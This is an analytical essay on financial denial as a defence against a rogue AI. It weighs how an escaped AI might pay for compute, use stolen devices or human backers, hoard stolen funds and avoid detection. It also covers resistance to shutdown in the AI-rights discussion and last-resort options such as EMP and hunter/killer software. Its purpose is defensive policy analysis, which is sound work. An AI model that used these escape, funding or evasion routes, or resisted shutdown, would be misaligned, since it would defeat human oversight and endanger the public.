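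Those cells were hard to detect because their finances were ordinary. Their members had jobs, bank accounts, credit cards and welfare payments, and often lived with their families. An AI has no legal identity, so it can't draw a salary or take out a loan in its own name, and trying to do so might stand out more than a junior doctor's purchases did in one of Oftedal's cases. North Korea's IT workers have earned wages from abroad under false identities, but they are real people who can appear on video calls and often have a government's support. An AI with willing human backers would be much more like the European cells.

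Human groups are least comparable to an AI in how they acquire skills. Al-Qaeda needed camps to train its recruits, and nine of the ten European cells with support from international terrorist groups had a member who had trained or fought abroad. An AI can copy its knowledge to another server in the time it takes to transfer a file. It might also trust its copies more than Aum's leaders could trust new recruits, although this depends on whether the copies keep the same aims. An AI would therefore spend almost nothing on a large part of what human organisations pay for, and it would keep its skills even if its income were cut off.

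In physical work, though, human groups have the advantage over an AI. Aum had money, buildings and thousands of members, but still lacked people who could do delicate laboratory work. An AI might know far more of the theory than Aum did, but it would start with nobody to do the physical work, and Aum's failure is a reason not to assume that money would get it skilled people.

Levitt and Bauer point out that sanctions also deter wealthy terrorist sympathisers who have businesses to lose. A rogue AI has no business or reputation to protect, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. Any deterrent effect would have to work through the people who might sell it compute, lend it an identity or run its errands, because they do have something to lose.

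An AI running on stolen compute is more like Islamic State at its height than a group that depends on banks. Islamic State supported itself from the territory it held. The AI would similarly rely on the machines it controlled, so losing them would hurt it more than losing a bank account.

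## When is cutting off money the right defence?

How much losing its income would hinder a rogue AI depends on its situation, as it does for human groups. A defender can judge this by asking five questions in order. If any answer is unfavourable, the defender has reason to consider another measure before asking banks to act.

1. Does the plan depend on purchases? An agent on its developer's processors buys nothing, so freezing an account would not affect it. An AI that rents servers has to pay every hour.
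2. Is there a free substitute? An AI that can't pay rent could move to stolen machines, and one that can't pay a helper could try to persuade somebody to work for nothing. The substitute also has to be good enough for the AI's aim. Hijacked TV boxes might keep a small model going, but they would be far too slow for an AI with customers to serve.
3. Can someone see the payment and refuse it? A bank can do both, and so can the issuer of a stablecoin. With Bitcoin, the refusal has to come from whoever is selling to the AI.
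4. Can a defender cut funds below the level at which they start to bind? An AI that had stolen $120 million would need about $210,000 a year to rent one GLM-5.2 server. Authorities would have to recover 99.8% of the money to leave it short within a year.
5. What does the control cost lawful users? Banks and their customers already pay a great deal for financial controls. Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports on a summit of about 170 participants, notes that nobody measures how much crime this spending prevents.

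How much a check harms lawful users depends heavily on how many of them have to pass it. Suppose 10 million people let AI agents use their bank accounts, and 100 rogue AIs use one account each. A check that catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones would flag 10,000 lawful customers to find 99 rogue AIs. If the same check covered only the 100,000 customers who rent large servers, and the 100 rogue AIs were among them, it would flag about 100 lawful customers to find the same number of rogue AIs. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is a reason to put checks where few lawful customers have to pass them.

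### How much money has to go missing?

Denial does not have to stop every payment. In the earlier growth example, a server brings in r = $30 an hour and costs p = $20, and adding another costs k = $5,000. If controls take away a share x of the revenue, then

growth rate = (r(1 − x) − p)/k per hour

Growth stops when r(1 − x) falls to p, so

break-even loss = 1 − p/r

which is one-third in this example. A smaller loss still helps. If the AI loses 20% of its revenue, it earns $24 an hour and keeps $4 of that after rent, and its doubling time rises from about 14 days to 36. Ten servers would become about 800 in three months without the loss, but only about 58 with it.

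The table shows how much the break-even loss depends on the profit margin.

| Situation | Revenue per server-hour | Rent per server-hour | Loss that ends growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | $22 | $20 | 9% |
| Some competition | $25 | $20 | 20% |
| The earlier example | $30 | $20 | 33% |
| Customers still pay close to human prices | $100 | $20 | 80% |
| Stolen compute | Any | $0 | 100% |

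Denial therefore works best when other sellers have already pushed down the price of the AI's work. It works much less well while customers still pay human prices, which is also when a rogue AI could grow fastest. The last row is even less favourable to denial than it looks, because an AI on stolen compute might not need revenue to grow, so taking all its earnings might have no effect.

Shutting down servers makes it easier to stop a rogue AI's growth by cutting off its money. If servers last 1,000 hours on average, the AI loses 0.1% of them every hour and has to spend $5 an hour per server on replacements. Its growth then stops when revenue falls by 17%, to $25 an hour per server. Without the shutdowns, financial controls would have to cut revenue by twice as much.

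The source of a 17% or 33% loss is less clear. Very little would come from seizure, because authorities intercept so little laundered money. Most would have to come from customers who refuse to pay an anonymous seller and from middlemen's fees. The AI would also recover some blocked income another way, so if controls blocked 40% of its payments and it recovered half of that, it would lose 20%. Nobody has measured these shares for an AI.

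A large theft brings in money all at once, so losing a third of it would barely matter to an AI that only wanted to keep running. Controls would have to act in the first hours or days, before the AI moved the money. Attendees at the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's summit heard that anti-scam centres in Hong Kong and Singapore sometimes manage this, because bank staff and police sit side by side and can stop a transfer before it leaves.

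### Which measure fits which case?

Each cell in the next table lists what a rogue AI would probably run out of first, the best defence, and how much confidence the evidence supports.

| Case | To keep running | To grow | To carry out one harmful act | To hold lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside its developer's systems | Time before discovery; monitoring agents (high) | Processors nobody is watching; compute limits for each agent (medium) | Access to outside people and systems; human approval for outside actions (medium) | Authority that people delegate to it; limits on what AI may decide (low) |
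| Escaped, pays for compute | Money; cutting income and freezing savings (medium) | Money at first, then sellers' permission; denial early and customer checks later (medium) | A skilled helper or a controlled material; screening dangerous goods (medium) | Chips and people's cooperation; customer checks on large orders (low) |
| Escaped, on stolen compute | Vulnerable machines; patching and cleaning them (high) | Fast processors it can hold on to; data-centre security (medium) | A skilled helper or a controlled material; screening dangerous goods (medium) | Control of whole data centres; data-centre security (low) |
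| Willing human backers | The backers' willingness; tracing payments to find them (medium) | Backers' money, then sellers' permission; freezing accounts and customer checks (low) | Skill or a controlled material; screening and police work (medium) | Support beyond the first backers; exposing the AI's role (low) |

Money is the binding constraint in only three of the table's 16 cells, and in two of those, sellers' permission replaces it as the AI grows. Confidence is highest where someone has tested a similar case, as METR did inside four AI companies and an internet provider did when it quarantined infected devices. The column on lasting power is based mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

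The case of an AI that rents a single server shows how the answers to the five questions determine a cell in the table. The AI has to buy compute, because the free substitutes are slow or risky. Sellers could refuse its payments, but only if they know who the customer is. Its income may be small enough to cut off. But a few months of savings would offset much of the effect of losing that income, and the AI could store its weights and wait, so confidence is only medium.

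The column on harmful acts assumes the act needs something physical, but a fraud or a deception may need only a month of compute. Cutting off the AI's money could prevent it if the AI hadn't already saved enough to rent that compute, and screening goods would be useless. Warning the intended victims would probably help more than either.

### Defences that do not depend on money

Protecting a model's weights would prevent all three escaped cases for that model and barely affect customers, who already use it through the developer's servers. But the protection has to work every time, because a single stolen copy is enough. It doesn't help with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, so a defender worried about those has to start with the hardware they would run on.

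Securing the developer's own machines limits what an agent can do inside the company and makes the weights harder to take. It burdens the company, mostly by slowing its researchers' work. It has the most direct evidence of any measure, from METR's test inside Anthropic.

Customer checks by compute sellers work against rich AIs as well as poor ones. They are weak against an AI that wants only a server or two and has little saved, which is the case where cutting off money works best. Using both defences would cover more cases than strengthening either one.

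Patching household devices and servers denies a rogue AI free compute. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that the second kind calls for immediate spending on resilience, to reduce the number of systems an AI could attack. Patching also helps lawful users by protecting them from ordinary criminals, even if no rogue AI ever appears. But somebody has to pay for it, and the owner of a cheap TV box has little reason to.

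Screening dangerous goods is the best defence in three cells of the table because it works the same way however rich the AI is and wherever it runs. Some companies that make DNA to order already compare requests with known pathogens. Dangerous goods have few sellers and few lawful buyers, so a careful check inconveniences few people. Screening cannot stop an attack that uses ordinary goods, such as the one in Nice, which used a rented truck.

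If all of these failed and an AI spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, while the power grid that people depend on could be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack.

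Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut the system down quickly. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

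The last option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would deny the AI compute directly by copying themselves and using up the processors it needed, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find and delete it. Hunter/killer programs could run in data centres set aside for them while the AI had to scavenge for compute, which might give them an advantage. But they might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of them too. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

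He concludes that none of the three is reliable, that countries should plan a joint response in advance, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusion has little bearing on a small outbreak. He also assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers. It is hard to see what such an AI would still need to buy, so cutting off its money would have to work long before it became that self-sufficient.

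### Starving an AI and finding it

Cutting off money works only if the AI runs short, but detection can work even against a rich AI because it requires only that the AI pays for something. Each payment might lead an investigator to a seller who knows which server it covers. Investigators may also be able to trace much more money than they can freeze, as happened after the Bybit theft, although a trail is useful only if someone at the end of it cooperates.

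The two aims can conflict, because when investigators freeze an account, the AI learns that someone has found it. Suppose an AI has ten servers and doubles them every two weeks. If investigators act at once, they remove the one server they know about, and the other nine become 18 two weeks later. If they watch the payments for two weeks instead, the AI will have 20 servers, but investigators may have traced 16 of them, and removing those leaves four. Since the surviving servers multiply at the same rate either way, waiting leaves fewer servers whenever it increases the share that investigators can find.

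That leaves out what the AI does while it is being watched. Two weeks is too long to watch an AI that is close to a harmful act. Waiting makes more sense when the AI is earning money and adding servers, especially if it would change how it pays after losing the first server.

Payment records might also show whether an AI is acting alone. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found that they needed to know who was behind the attack, a key need because the answer would shape the international response. The exercise did not test whether financial records could provide that answer, but rent paid from a government's account or a backer's would be strong evidence.

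### What banks and regulators do now

Banks began to restrict AI agents in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse. Some customers had given such assistants their passwords, but JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab do not let outside agents log in with them, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo chose not to block agents, but since November 24 its terms have treated whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account while it works out who is liable for an agent's payments.

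Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying there could be thousands of "rogue agents". He seems to have meant assistants that exceed a customer's instructions rather than AIs outside anyone's control. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, there were no known confirmed losses to customers. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though a source told Reuters that the bank had not seen any rogue ones.

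The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from an account that pays 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and The Paypers reports that paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The restrictions therefore cost some lawful customers interest, though they could still move the money themselves.

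Against an escaped AI, these limits would mainly make it harder to use other people's bank accounts. They don't affect cryptocurrency, and a willing backer could log in and make the payment personally. It is also uncertain how many agents the banks catch. National Law Review states that an agent with a customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer, while a banking source quoted by Gulf News said that banks typically spot and block such transactions. Schwab stops 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, but that figure excludes any it doesn't notice.

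For cryptocurrency, Marino and Juels want researchers to develop similar limits, including caps on what an agent may hold and spend, wallets that also require a human signature, reversible transactions, and kill switches for smart contracts. They also suggest that stablecoin platforms ask for proof of human approval when a payment looks unusual, though they warn that an AI might persuade people to approve requests without much thought. Most of these measures would restrain only an agent whose developer had built them in. An escaped AI could use a wallet without them, so controls at stablecoin issuers and exchanges matter more against it.

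International bodies have mostly issued warnings and voluntary guidance. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) describes proposals from the Financial Stability Board, which advises on risks to the world's financial system. One is that financial firms require human approval for their agents' transactions above a certain size. A GLM-5.2 server costs about $580 a day to rent, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary business payments would probably exempt the rent too.

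The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has studied AI agents and warned that they could operate millions of accounts and move criminal money in amounts too small to form a pattern, according to Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026). FATF's rules for cryptocurrency would restrict an AI's choices, but in April 2026 only 51 of 149 jurisdictions largely complied with them. CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some criminal networks have created stablecoins that can resist freezing.

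The US Treasury has been easing its requirements for banks and companies. In August it permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to its financial crimes agency, FinCEN, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). None of the rule changes in that quarterly survey concerns AI agents. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) reports that in November FinCEN proposed to spare banks from repeating checks on a company's owners. These changes lower costs for lawful users, but an investigator would want ownership records when a company with no obvious business rents servers.

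FinCEN's reasoning is closer to the break-even calculation than these changes suggest. In its April proposal, FinCEN accepts that an effective programme need not prevent every minor misuse, and asks banks to concentrate on their riskiest customers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). By that standard, an AI renting one server might count as a minor misuse while it stayed small, which is when cutting off its money would work best.

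### Should an AI have a lawful way to earn?

These measures are all meant to keep money away from an AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue instead that future AIs at least as capable as humans should be able to own property, including money, make contracts and sue for harm done to them, as companies already can.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI belongs to its developer. The developer has good reason to switch the AI off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong, so the AI has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

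An example with invented payoffs shows how trade could change this. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose trade adds T to each side's payoff if both stay peaceful. Against a peaceful opponent, staying peaceful yields 3 + T and attacking still yields 4, so peace is better whenever T is greater than 1. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because attacking yields 2 and staying peaceful yields 1. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are "not a panacea".

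They think contracts would succeed where a simple promise not to switch an AI off would fail. People could break such a promise as AIs became more capable, and it would help one side only at the other's expense. A contract to exchange computing power for a medical discovery benefits both sides, and a court can enforce it because the stakes are limited. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, unlike a rogue AI in hiding.

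Critics doubt several steps of the proposal. Questions in AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) included whether rights would lead to war with AIs, which AIs would get them, and whether they are compatible with other safety measures. The worry about war can be added to the payoffs. If wealth makes an AI stronger, so that attacking gives it a payoff of 4 + w, trade has to be worth more than 1 + w to keep the peace. An AI that got rich through trade could raise w faster than T. Marino and Juels would presumably be uneasy about the proposal too, since they regard even access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability.

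Another doubt is whether people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AIs at some tasks, and that both sides can gain from trade even if they don't. Suppose an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 units of bookkeeping in an hour, while a person can do one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of research for each unit of bookkeeping it does, so it can gain by paying the person to do the books. But if it can rent another agent like itself for 50 cents to $1.15 an hour, it will not pay the person more than a tenth of that, or 5 to 12 cents an hour, because the agent does ten times as much bookkeeping. Trade could therefore continue, but people might not earn enough from it to live on. The argument is stronger if compute stays scarce, because renting more agents would then cost more.

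Deciding who owns what would also be difficult. If an AI runs 48 copies of itself, a court would have to decide whether they share one bank account or have 48. If the copies have the same aims, taking one copy's property might not deter the others.

A lawful route could still make financial denial more effective. If taxes and fees took 10% of lawful revenue in the growth example, an AI would keep $7 an hour per server after rent. It could keep $10 by hiding, so it would have no financial reason to come forward. If controls took 20% of hidden income, hiding would leave it only $4, and an AI whose main goal was to earn money would do better operating openly, where people could see its accounts. It would also double about every 21 days instead of every 36, so whoever offered the lawful route would be accepting a larger AI in exchange for being able to monitor it.
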